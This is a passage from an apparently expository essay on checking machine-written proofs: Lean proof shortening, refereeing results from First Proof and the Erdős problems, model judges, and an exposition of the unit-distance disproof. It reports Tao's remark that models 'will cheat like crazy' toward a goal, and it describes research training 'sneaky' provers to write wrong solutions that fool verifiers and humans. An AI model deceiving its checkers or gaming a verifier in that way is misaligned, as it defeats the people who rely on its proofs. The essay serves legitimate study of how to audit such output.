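Suppose the original proof has 200 tokens and the model makes four attempts. Lean accepts three, which have 150, 120 and 260 tokens, and rejects the fourth, which has 90. The scores are 150, 120, 200 and 200, so min@4 is 120 and red@4 is 40%.

Averages of the two measures can rank systems differently. For example, given one proof of 100 tokens and another of 1,000, a system that cuts the short proof to 20 tokens and leaves the long one unchanged has an average reduction of 40%. A system that cuts the long proof to 600 tokens and leaves the short one unchanged has an average reduction of 20%, although it removes five times as many tokens.

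There were almost no examples of long proofs paired with shorter versions, so Gu and colleagues made their own. They trained a model to turn written solutions into Lean outlines with `sorry` in the gaps, and made each gap into a separate theorem. This produced 518,000 theorems. They discarded those that Lean's automation could prove by itself, and the prover Goedel-Prover-V2 found proofs for 145,000 of the rest.

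The model was trained on these proofs in rounds, a method called expert iteration. In each round, the model wrote four simplifications of every proof, and Lean picked out the shortest valid one. The model then learned from the pairs of original and simplified proofs in which the length fell by at least 20%, and the next round started from the shortened proofs. Another version of the model had two such rounds followed by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the fraction of the proof the model removed.

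The table gives average reductions on proofs that the linter had already cleaned. MiniF2F is a collection of competition problems, mostly easier than those in PutnamBench.

| Model | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, 32 attempts | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| Expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
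| Reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

Reinforcement learning gives the best single attempt but makes attempts more alike, so further attempts help less. Gu and colleagues got their best results by feeding the shortest proof back into the expert-iteration model eight times. The average miniF2F proof shrank from 334 tokens to 75, and the average PutnamBench proof from 1,468 to 811. The average reductions per proof, 87.9% and 57.2%, are larger than the reductions in average length because long proofs were harder to shorten.

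They also shortened four of Seed-Prover's Olympiad proofs by 44% to 54%, using about 3,000 GPU-hours per problem. They shortened each lemma's proof separately and left the lemma statements unchanged. An auditor can therefore keep her notes on the statements, but any badly chosen lemma stays in the proof.

### Whether a shorter proof is easier to audit

Shortening a proof sometimes leaves the argument as a mathematician would describe it. The proof that T(n) = n! + 2ⁿ, for example, fell from 320 tokens to 34, and what remains is an induction with three starting cases and one general step.

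Another example from Gu and colleagues is less encouraging. Given three equations, 3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9 and a + b + 3c = 19, the problem is to show that abc = −56. The original proof uses 214 tokens to find a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7, and then multiplies them. The shortened proof has 11 tokens:

```lean
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

The shortened proof no longer includes the values of b and c. `nlinarith`, an automatic tactic for inequalities and equations that involve products, finishes the proof without showing the steps. A reader who wants to check the answer by hand has to solve the equations again.

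Shortening can also replace an argument with a mass of cases. These two Lean proofs show that the square of a number below 300 never leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4:

```lean
theorem squares_short (n : ℕ) (h : n < 300) : n * n % 4 ≠ 3 := by
  interval_cases n <;> norm_num

theorem squares_long (n : ℕ) (h : n < 300) : n * n % 4 ≠ 3 := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl | rfl⟩ := Nat.even_or_odd' n
  · have h₁ : 2 * k * (2 * k) = 4 * (k * k) := by ring
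    omega
  · have h₂ : (2 * k + 1) * (2 * k + 1) = 4 * (k * k + k) + 1 := by ring
    omega
```

The short proof tests 300 numbers one at a time. This automation meets Macbeth's standard, since the reader knows exactly what the computer did. But only the long proof gives the reason, which is that even squares leave remainder 0 and odd squares leave remainder 1. It also doesn't assume that n is below 300, so a reader can see that the theorem holds for every n.

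Compilation time can help an auditor notice such replacements. Gu and colleagues found that most shortened proofs compiled faster, but some became much slower because a short brute-force method had replaced a longer but faster one. In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) also found that length is a poor guide to compilation time, since a short tactic can require a lot of computation. If a proof has become shorter but slower, some of its reasoning has probably moved inside a tactic.

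*Lean Refactor* lets the user choose between the shortest proof and one that compiles quickly. An existing language model rewrites the proof using a database of 9,237 strategies, each labelled with the compilation time it tends to save. *Lean Refactor* removed over 70% of the tokens from competition proofs but just over 20% from proofs in research projects. Lu and colleagues point out that research proofs depend on many more lemmas from elsewhere, which makes them harder to rework. Several of these projects are also largely human-written, so their proofs may have had less to remove.

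A shortened proof may follow a different argument, so an auditor should compare the Lean code with a written proof before anyone shortens the code. For other purposes, she can keep both versions and read whichever is clearer.

### Measures other than length

Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, trained a model of the same size to improve a proof by any of three measures: the number of tactics, the number of outside lemmas the proof names, and its modularity, roughly the number of separate subproofs. The model writes several versions of each proof and learns from pairs in which one version scores better than the other. It also receives the proof states, the statements of relevant lemmas and an informal summary of the argument.

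One of their examples shows that the modal logic KDB proves everything that KD proves, because it has all of KD's axioms. The original one-line proof applied a general lemma and left the comparison of axioms to automation. The more modular version states separately that comparing the axioms is enough and that KDB has all of KD's. It is longer, but many readers would find it clearer.

Ahuja and colleagues chose the measures with experts in formal mathematics but describe them as "proxies rather than reviewer-validated measures". They concede that better scores do not show that a library's maintainers would prefer the new proof. A proof that names fewer lemmas may still rely on just as many through tactics such as `simp` and `omega`. A proof can also score well on modularity by using the fake modularity that Fu and colleagues warn about in their rubric. Ahuja and colleagues filter out many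 trivial subproofs, but not all.

Even with an agreed measure of legibility, finding the best version of a proof can be very hard. Karol Pąk proved that optimising some of these measures is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method finds the best version every time. This matters less to an auditor, who needs a version she can read but not necessarily the best one.

### What lemmas do to the length of a proof

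In proof theory, the branch of logic that studies proofs as mathematical objects, a cut means proving an intermediate claim and then using it. Lean's `have` makes a cut inside a proof, and citing a lemma works in much the same way. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed that, in standard systems of logic, one can eliminate every cut from a proof. The basic idea is to replace each use of a claim with its proof.

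An example from Aryal proves a ≤ c + 1 from the hypotheses `h₁ : a ≤ b` and `h₂ : b ≤ c`. The proof first establishes a ≤ c, names this claim h₃, and finishes with `Nat.le_succ_of_le h₃`. Without this cut, the proof is `Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans h₁ h₂)`, which is shorter because h₃ was used only once, so naming it avoided no repetition.

Cuts save space when a proof uses a claim repeatedly. Suppose a proof has 30 lemmas, each of which uses the previous one twice, and the theorem uses the last one twice. Without cuts, the proof would contain 2³⁰ (more than a billion) copies of the first lemma's proof. Some proofs in mathlib have hundreds of nested cuts, and Aryal calculates that these proofs would be 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times as large without cuts.

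Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov showed that, in the worst case, eliminating cuts makes a proof larger than any fixed tower of exponentials, such as $2^{2^{2^n}}$, where n is the original size. In 1984 George Boolos gave a logical inference that can be proved in a few pages with lemmas, but whose proof without them would not fit in the physical universe. These cases are extreme, but they show that removing intermediate claims is not a general way to shorten proofs.

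There is a simple test of whether a claim saves space. If its proof has size s and the rest of the argument uses it u times, naming it pays off when

$$
(u-1)\,s > u+1 .
$$

The left side is the size of the copies avoided, and the right side is the size added by naming the claim. With a proof of size 10 and three uses, the left side is 20 and the right side is 4. With one use, the left side is always zero.

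### Intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs

Aryal used this test to compare machine-written proofs with human ones. The comparison used proof terms with at least 10 steps, about 26,000 from a random sample of 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's mathematics repository and 143,000 from mathlib. Because mathlib's reviewers polish its proofs, Aryal added two human research efforts, the formalisations of Carleson's theorem and of sphere eversion (turning a sphere inside out).

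| Measure | mathlib | Human research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs with an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% |
| Proofs larger with their claims than without them | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Available compression realised | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same, in proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

To find the available compression, Aryal's program removes all the intermediate claims from a proof and looks for repeated pieces. It then calculates how much smaller the proof would be if each piece were proved once and reused, wherever that saves space. The realised share is the fraction of this saving that the proof's original intermediate claims achieve. OpenAI's proofs name many things they use only once and repeat others they could have named.

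The 40% figure needs some care because a proof can be larger with its intermediate claims only if it has some. Among proofs with intermediate claims, about 85% of OpenAI's and 76% of mathlib's are larger when the claims are included. Most of the overall gap arises because OpenAI's proofs contain intermediate claims much more often.

A claim used only once makes a proof longer, but it may still be what a reader needs, because it organises the argument. The declarative proof of `even_of_sq` in the previous section contains two such claims, `h₁` and `h₂`. Even in mathlib, 74% of intermediate claims are used only once.

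The possible reductions in size are also small. In percentages converted from Aryal's logarithmic units, an average OpenAI proof is about 5% larger than it would be with the best selection of its own claims, compared with 1% for mathlib. Naming the repeated pieces would shrink the version without claims by about 8% on average, while OpenAI's existing claims shrink it by about 2%. Only about 1% of OpenAI's proofs could have been half the size with better-chosen claims. An auditor could look for these proofs, since a large repeated piece often means that a useful lemma is missing.

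Aryal took several precautions against misleading differences. Tactics such as `omega` insert long, repetitive certificates into the proof term, whose pieces no author can name. The last row of the table therefore excludes proofs that call automation, and the gap is narrower there but still present. Longer proofs might also be harder to organise, so Aryal compared proofs of similar size. Mathlib still achieved more of the available compression in every group except the smallest proofs.

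Another check used a theorem about how removing one cut can create others. In more than half of the mathlib proofs to which the theorem applied, the program's measurements contradicted it. Aryal traced the contradictions to errors in how the program handled definitions and substitutions. After the corrections, the measurements agreed with the theorem in every proof.

Some first impressions of OpenAI's proofs changed on closer analysis. The proofs are longer than mathlib's, but mostly because they call more automation. They also seemed to have slightly more to gain from their own intermediate claims, but this difference disappeared in proofs without automation. With 67 projects, OpenAI's separate lemmas seemed to save more space than mathlib's, but with 94 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Unused hypotheses are more common in OpenAI's proofs than in mathlib's, but they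 are at least as common in the human research projects as in OpenAI's, so they may be typical of research code in general.

The study is a preprint by a single author, Aryal, who ran it on a laptop and had the coding agent Claude Code write all the software. Aryal has published the code and results, so others can check them. The comparison with human research is the weakest part, because it rests on 11 compiled projects from only two efforts. The program counts two pieces as repeated only if they are identical, whereas a good lemma is usually a general statement that a proof applies to different cases.

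Aryal measured proof terms, but people read scripts and prose. A proof term can be compact even when its script is unreadable. The figures are good evidence that OpenAI's model organises proofs differently from mathlib's contributors, but nobody has tested whether readers find the more compressed proofs easier to follow.

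## Checking a written proof that has no formal version

More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release had no formal proof, so an auditor cannot run a kernel or measure a proof term and has to referee the prose. Formalising a written proof can be a huge undertaking. OpenAI's written disproof of the unit distance conjecture is 18 pages long, but a later formalisation took 1.2 million lines of Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*. Most of the extra length came from proving a deep theorem that the paper could cite but Mathlib did not contain.

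### Why style is a poor guide

Tao says that because of AI, referees can no longer rely on bad writing as a sign of bad mathematics. He also told Live Science that models given a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it.

Referee reports from First Proof support him. In this project, mathematicians give AI systems research problems that they have solved themselves but not published. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected expert reports on 39 machine-written solutions for *First Proof Second Batch*. One solution to Problem 8 was lucid, but its crucial step was only a vague paragraph appealing to standard arguments. One solution to Problem 7 never defined a word that it used throughout, and a referee called it the most poorly written of the four, but it was correct.

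The October manuscripts drew similar complaints. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in an article republished by ACS (2026), Australia's professional body for computing, that a senior colleague could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. A journal editor could fairly reject such papers even though their theorems may be true.

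Uneven detail in a proof can help an auditor decide where to start. Abouzaid and colleagues found that machine-generated solutions often covered routine steps meticulously and glossed over the hardest ones. One correct solution included the justification "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". When algebra this simple is written out but a difficult claim is only described as standard, the auditor should check that claim first.

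### How often the proofs are wrong

Announcements of machine-generated proofs do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many problems the systems attempted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdos* quotes a lecture in which Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Tests in which people graded every answer are more informative.

In the first batch of First Proof, in February 2026, the organisers did not yet grade the attempts. *First Proof* (2026) published ten research questions with encrypted answers and gave the public a week to try the questions. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) rated at least five of the company's ten attempts as very likely correct. OpenAI had thought the same of its attempt at Problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis.

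For the second batch, the organisers ran four systems themselves and removed the systems' names from the solutions. Two or three specialists refereed each one. To separate minor from major revisions, the organisers asked whether a referee would trust a competent colleague to repair the error without reviewing the repair. A correct and comprehensible solution could not fall below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. Counting that category as a pass, the editors' decisions were:

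| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed. ProofCouncil has only nine results because a technical fault left it without an answer to one problem, and timeouts disrupted Momus's run. The organisers had also tested the problems on slightly weaker models and kept only those that the models failed to solve, so a company that publishes its best results should have a lower error rate. Several rejected solutions were presented as incomplete, and these take an auditor little time. A rejected ChatGPT solution to Problem 5 was more dangerous because it was presented as a complete proof and contained an error that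 a non-expert would struggle to find.

The organisers took this difference into account in the third batch, released on 14 October. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), wrong proofs could score below zero, while blank answers and acknowledged partial results scored zero for correctness. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil correctly solved 9 of the 10 problems, GPT-6 Astra 7, MerLean 4, Siege 3 and Humanize 0. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five. The best systems appear to have improved since June, but the problems and the scoring both changed, so *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches.

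Google DeepMind's study of the Erdős problems had the most discouraging result. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an agent called Aletheia on 700 problems that the Erdős Problems website listed as open. The agent's own verifier, which works in ordinary language, passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Human graders could reach a verdict on 200 of them:

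| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Most of the first-round graders were not experts in the relevant areas, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they may have sacrificed accuracy for speed. The agent is also nearly a year old. Even so, the middle row is a useful warning, because about four-fifths of the correct proofs answered the wrong question.

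Nobody has refereed the whole October release. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within two days because of an elementary error and amended several others whose mistakes invalidated their results. The share of flawed manuscripts could be much higher than the withdrawal rate of less than half a percent, which excludes the amended manuscripts and reflects only two days of reading by volunteers.

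### An order of work

In February 2026, as the first answers from First Proof were about to come out, Tao recommended the guidance on the Erdős Problems website, which had been dealing with AI-generated proofs for months. He thought much of the advice applied to other problems too. He particularly recommended formalising the argument, but warned that a Lean certificate can be worthless if no Lean expert supervised it. The faults found by First Proof's referees and by Feng and colleagues suggest where to look in the parts of a proof that remain in prose.

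The auditor should begin by restating the theorem with all its definitions and comparing it with the original question. Aletheia often confused two valid meanings of a technical term, such as additive and Dirichlet convolution. Both sum products f(a)g(b) of two functions f and g, but additive convolution uses the pairs of positive integers with a + b = n, and Dirichlet convolution uses those with ab = n. If f and g are always 1, then at n = 6 the additive version gives 5 and the Dirichlet version gives 4. A proof about one therefore doesn't answer a question about the other. The published question may itself be wrong. Aletheia correctly solved Problem 75 as stated on the website, which had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts found that Erdős had misstated his own problem in that paper.

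Next, the mathematician should list every result the proof cites, find each one in its source and check its hypotheses. Referees reported missing or incorrect references in more than half of the First Proof solutions. For Problem 4, ChatGPT attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The theorem was essentially the one ChatGPT had to prove, and the paper contains no such result.

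The error in ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5 was harder to spot. The problem is to decide whether a certain random process can have more than one invariant measure, meaning a probability distribution that stays the same as the process runs. The proof cited a theorem as if it held for every starting point, but it holds only for almost every starting point with respect to one particular invariant measure. A second invariant measure could be concentrated entirely on the exceptional points, and the proof had to rule this out. An auditor who looked for the word "almost" in the cited source would have found the gap.

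If the authors claim a result is new, the literature search has to go further. Feng and colleagues found this harder than checking the mathematics. At one point they counted nine new solutions by Aletheia, but further searching reduced the count to five. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one of the problems. Aletheia may have reproduced work from its training data without attribution, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". In First Proof, several solutions to Problem 2 even reused the labels from a paper by Richard Schwartz without crediting him for the argument.

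Extreme cases are a cheap way to test a claim. Problem 3 concerns nonnegative weights w₁, …, w_m that add up to 1, and independent random variables v₁, …, v_m, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. For which p is it always true that

$$
\Pr\Big[\sum_{i=1}^m w_i v_i\ge p\Big]\ge p\,?
$$

With two equal weights and p between 1/2 and 1, the sum reaches p only if both variables are 1. This has probability p², which is less than p. With three equal weights and p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two of the variables must be 1, and the probability is

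$$
3p^2-2p^3 = p-p(1-p)(1-2p) < p .
$$

At p = 0.4, for example, it is 0.352. These two cases refute any proof that claims the inequality for a value of p between 1/3 and 1 other than 1/2, but they do not show that the inequality holds for smaller values.

Changing the scale is another quick test. Guth's problem compares two four-dimensional boxes with side lengths R₁ ≤ … ≤ R₄ and S₁ ≤ … ≤ S₄, and one of its two possible conclusions is

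$$
R_1R_2R_3R_4 > k\,S_1S_2^{1/2}S_3^{3/2}S_4 .
$$

If both boxes become c times as large, each side of this inequality grows by a factor of c⁴, because the exponents on the right add up to 4. The first page of Momus's solution had two inequalities in which the left side grew by a factor of c⁴ and the right side by a factor of c⁵. Neither can hold at every scale, so a referee could reject both without following the argument.

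The auditor should then ask why the problem was hard and find the lines where the proof overcomes the difficulty. The people who set Problem 3 had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that reaching 1/3 might be as hard as fully proving the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which has been only partly resolved in almost 40 years. Two purported solutions for the whole range up to 1/3 reduced the problem to a pair of lemmas cited from the literature. Those lemmas contained all the difficulty, but they were not in the cited sources, and referees found a counterexample to one.

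In a good proof, this search leads to a real argument. The classical methods failed on Problem 5 because a term in the equation was too irregular. ProofCouncil's solution controls that term in its first lemma, and the rest is standard. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless, though they wanted the lemma's importance explained before its proof. An auditor with only a day should spend most of it on that lemma.

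Constants are worth recomputing because a slip in one can reveal an error in the argument that produced it. One reviewer of OpenAI's August results independently derived the constant in the chapter on the Cohn–Elkies bound, which limits the density of sphere packings. Sienicki and Sienicki give it as

$$
\alpha_*=\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(\frac{2\pi}{e}\Big)\approx 0.6044 .
$$

The agreement is evidence that the signs and normalisations behind this number are correct, but the reviewer did not rederive all the estimates it depends on. Another reviewer asked for a full derivation of an optimisation in Chapter 10 that the manuscript describes only as "direct".

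Any step that still looks doubtful is the one to formalise first. An auditor who doubted the inequality for three equal weights could give Lean just that claim:

```lean
theorem three_weights (p : ℝ) (h₁ : 0 < p) (h₂ : p < 1 / 2) :
    3 * p ^ 2 - 2 * p ^ 3 < p := by
  have h : 0 < p * (1 - p) * (1 - 2 * p) :=
    mul_pos (mul_pos h₁ (by linarith)) (by linarith)
  nlinarith [h]
```

If a lemma relies on a deep theorem that mathlib lacks, a mathematician can make that theorem a hypothesis. The kernel then checks that the lemma follows from the hypothesis, and she compares the hypothesis with the published theorem. In the unit distance proof, this would have avoided most of the 1.2 million lines.

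### Checking the source file

An objection to a proof needs checking too. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an apparent error in OpenAI's chapter on quantum games that players repeat n times. The proof uses the condition

$$
\frac{1}{n-|D|}\sum_{i\notin D}\Pr(\overline{W_i}\mid W_D)>\delta .
$$

Here D is a set of rounds, W_D is the event that the players win all of them, and the bar over W_i means that they lose round i. The condition is therefore that the average chance of losing one of the remaining rounds is greater than δ. The program that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the auditors in an early audit read a condition about winning and wrongly reported that the proof had swapped winning and losing.

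Suppose δ is 0.1 and the players win each remaining round 95% of the time. The chance of losing is then 0.05, so the real condition is false. The altered condition uses the chance of winning, which is 0.95, so it is true. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and one could construct a counterexample to that formula. The auditors withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

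Anyone who reports an error should first compare the formula with the typeset page, or with the LaTeX source if available. This matters most when the objection depends on a small mark such as a bar, a minus sign or an index. It also matters when a language model reads the proof, because the user may have given it extracted text instead of the page.

### What a second model's verdict is worth

Models can read manuscripts much faster than people can, but they can be too generous as referees. *QEDBench* (2026) compared model judges with human graders on university-level proofs and found that several judges scored too high. Four of them inflated the average score by up to 0.18, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.36. For comparison, human graders gave the proofs of the best model in the study an average of 0.91. The most generous judge, Llama 4 Maverick, is old by now, but the result shows why a model judge needs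 testing against human graders before anyone relies on it.

When correct proofs are rare, most of the proofs that a fairly accurate judge passes can be wrong. More than two-thirds of the gradable answers that Aletheia's verifier passed were wrong. Yet if all 488 answers it discarded were flawed, it caught 78% of the flawed answers.

A judge can also reject a proof for the wrong reason. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) therefore builds a test from the second batch of First Proof that records, for every error the referees reported, the faulty passage and what is wrong with it. The models may search the web, but not GitHub or the First Proof website, where they could find the referee reports. The test leaves out one system whose proofs had very many errors. It also leaves out all the solutions on which referees disagreed, so a good score would show less about borderline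 proofs, where an auditor most needs help.

In an earlier test, *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used papers that had been posted on arXiv and later withdrawn. Of the models tested, OpenAI's o3 was the best at identifying the critical problems. But other language models judged the answers, so the ranking also depends on those judges.

A second judge adds much less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 31.5% of a set of proofs are correct, as in Aletheia's 200 graded answers, and a judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of flawed ones. If the judge accepts a proof, the chance it is correct rises to 67%. If a second judge with the same accuracy and independent errors also accepts it, the chance rises to 90%. If the second judge always repeats the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 67%.

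In First Proof, UCLA Moonshot and ChatGPT made the same mistakes on Problem 3. Both systems used GPT-5.5 Pro, and theirs were the two solutions that claimed the whole range. Both solutions relied on a lemma comparing weighted sums with binomial ones and another about the tail of a binomial distribution, and both wrongly attributed these lemmas to the literature. Someone who saw only that the two systems agreed might have taken that as confirmation.

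A second model's verdict is better evidence if that model comes from a different company and hasn't seen the first review. The second model should also work from the original source, because two models that read the same damaged PDF text may find the same imaginary error. The prompt should not suggest the answer. Models from different companies may still share some misconceptions, because they learn from much of the same mathematical literature.

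How a model reached its verdict on a proof matters less once it identifies a specific error. If it gives a counterexample to Lemma 4, anyone can check the counterexample, even if the same model wrote the proof. A general verdict is much less useful. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the October results, it called the result "a serious hallucination", but the part of its answer that she quotes does not identify a false step that readers could check.

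Auditors should also record the reason for each verdict. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system that sends proofs to verifiers based on Gemini, GPT and Claude. In one run, the Gemini and GPT verifiers rejected a faulty proof, but the Claude verifier returned a technical error without assessing it. The system counted the error as a third rejection, so the result looked unanimous. The same fault would also add a rejection to a correct proof.

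### Training models to write proofs that people can check

Another approach is to train the model to write proofs that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school maths problems, after finding that training only for correct answers can make solutions harder to follow. They trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that a small verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect solutions that fool it. They also trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and repeated the whole process in rounds.

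In simplified form, let c be 1 if a solution is correct and 0 if it is not, and let v be the verifier's confidence in it, from 0 to 1. The rewards are then

$$
\text{helpful: } c\,v,
\qquad
\text{sneaky: } (1-c)\,v .
$$

The helpful prover gets a reward of 0.9 for a correct solution if the verifier is 90% confident in it, but only 0.4 if obscure writing lowers that confidence to 40%. A wrong solution gets no reward, however convincing it is. The verifier has to be trained on convincing errors, which the sneaky prover supplies.

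During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People who checked solutions under time pressure also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on. But the same training produced a sneaky prover whose errors became harder for them to catch.

Training for two goals can also reduce accuracy, a loss called the legibility tax. Suppose a model can solve a problem with an obscure method that is right 90% of the time or a simpler one that is right 70% of the time. If the verifier's confidence in a correct solution is 0.5 for the obscure method and 0.9 for the simple one, the expected rewards are 0.45 and 0.63, so the model learns to use the simple method even though that method is wrong more often.

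*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by using two models, a solver trained only to be correct and a translator that rewrites the solver's answer in a form the verifier can check. In the example, the solver could keep the more accurate method and leave the explanation to the translator. The paper proves that the equilibria of this game are exactly the translators that are both checkable and faithful to the solver's answer. In its experiments, training was stable and there was no legibility tax.

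A faithful translation of a wrong proof would also help an auditor, because it should make the error easier to find. But the verifier in Kirchner and colleagues' game learns from solutions already known to be right or wrong, and an open problem has no known answer to check solutions against. Lemmas with formal versions could provide some of the missing training data, since the kernel can confirm which of them are true.

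## Rewriting a machine's proof so that people can use it

Mathematicians can be satisfied that a machine-written proof is correct and still learn little from it. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* reports that Tao calls the remaining work "proof digestion", which means streamlining the proof, explaining it to others and connecting it to earlier literature. Experts did this most thoroughly in 2026 for OpenAI's unit distance proof.

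### The unit distance argument

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give the disproof in about four pages and then add their reflections. They worked from a version whose exposition people had already improved with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after the model produced the mathematics in one attempt. The paper lists nine authors, although Kallel and El Louadi mention five.

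The proof generalises Erdős's construction, which uses a square grid whose points (a, b) can be treated as complex numbers a + bi. In this grid, 16 points lie at distance √65 from the origin, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Almost every point of a large grid therefore has 16 others at that distance, and dividing all the coordinates by √65 turns these distances into 1. Replacing 65 with numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways gives about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ unit distances among n points, where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows.

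OpenAI's model found a way to keep the exponent above 1. Its construction starts with a lattice, a regular grid of points, in a space with f complex coordinates. Let U be the set of lattice points whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. The construction uses the n points of the lattice (or of a shifted copy, if necessary) whose coordinates are all at most R in absolute value. Adding an element of U to a point well inside this region gives another of the n points. Keeping only one coordinate of each point gives n points in the ordinary plane, and any two that came from lattice points differing by an element of U are at distance 1.

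For suitable lattices, there are constants a and b such that n is at most $a^f$ and the number of unit distances is at least $b^f/2$. If b > a > 1, then

$$
\tfrac12\,b^f=\tfrac12\,(a^f)^{\log b/\log a}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,n^{\log b/\log a}.
$$

The exponent is greater than 1 and does not depend on f, so letting f grow refutes the conjecture.

To get b > a, we need a U with at least $u^f$ elements, for a large enough u. These elements come from factorisation. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and the quotient of the two factors,

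$$
\frac{2+i}{2-i}=\frac{3+4i}{5},
$$

has absolute value 1. The same works in larger number fields, which extend the rational numbers by roots of polynomials. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a prime p splits into f conjugate pairs of factors. There are k + 1 ways to take k factors from one pair, and so $(k+1)^f$ ways to do this for all the pairs. These combinations are ideals, which need not correspond to actual numbers, but they fall into h classes, and the quotient of two ideals in the same class does correspond to a number. Dividing that number by its complex conjugate gives an element of U.

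By the pigeonhole principle, some class contains at least $(k+1)^f/h$ of the combinations. Since h is at most $r^{2f}$, where r is a bound on the field's root discriminant (a measure of its complexity),

$$
|U|\ge\Big(\frac{k+1}{r^2}\Big)^f .
$$

A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives a tower of fields of increasing degree in which r stays fixed and p still splits, so k can be as large as necessary. In the paper's example, p is 101 and r is 510,510.

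### What the experts changed

The model's proof used t different primes, each to the first power, so $2^t$ took the place of k + 1. To make more primes split, the model had to let more primes ramify (divide the discriminant), which makes r larger, so it had to show that $2^t$ still grows faster than the relevant power of r. After reading the proof, Sawin suggested using a high power of a single prime, which makes this comparison trivial.

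| | Model's proof | Rewritten proof |
|---|---|---|
| Primes that must split | t of them | One, such as 101 |
| Power of each prime | 1 | As high as necessary |
| Main comparison | $2^t$ with a power of r, where a larger t requires a larger r | k + 1 with a power of r, where r is fixed |
| Tower of fields | Built in steps of degree 3 | Built in steps of degree 2 |

Alon and colleagues also recognised known ideas in the model's proof. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar pigeonhole argument on class groups. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already constructed towers in which infinitely many primes split. The model's proof used a weaker version of their argument, so the experts could cite the stronger theorem instead. The new idea was to let the degree of the field grow. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of Alon's co-authors, criticised the model's paper for not properly citing this related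 work.

The new version states its lemma about U more generally than the theorem needs, to help readers who want to modify the method, so the proof is not simpler in every respect.

Sawin explains why the obvious generalisation, taking more and more points from a fixed number field, fails. A polished proof would normally omit this explanation. Using all the suitable primes up to size X gives about $2^{X/(2\log X)}$ elements for U, but the number of points n grows like $e^{cX}$. Each point therefore has about $n^{c'/\log\log n}$ others at distance 1, for some constant c′. This is Erdős's bound again, whichever field one chooses, so the calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He thought of increasing the degree, but calls it "a very scary dynamic".

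Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how much of a proof is new to an expert. If she could reconstruct the proof in time T from a list of hints s bits long, its difficulty is roughly $2^s+T$. For the unit distance problem, he would start by telling her to look for a counterexample and to generalise the grid. Next would be Sawin's hint to try fields of increasing degree but keep the primes bounded. Gowers admits that he is speculating, but such a list is a good test of whether someone has found the main idea. An auditor can give it to a colleague who has not read the proof and see how much of the proof she can reconstruct.

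Others soon found the result useful. The rewritten proof gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 · 10⁻³⁸, but Sawin's explicit bound is much better. By early June, people were publishing optimised certificates for explicit bounds, according to the references in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026).

### Recovering an argument from Lean

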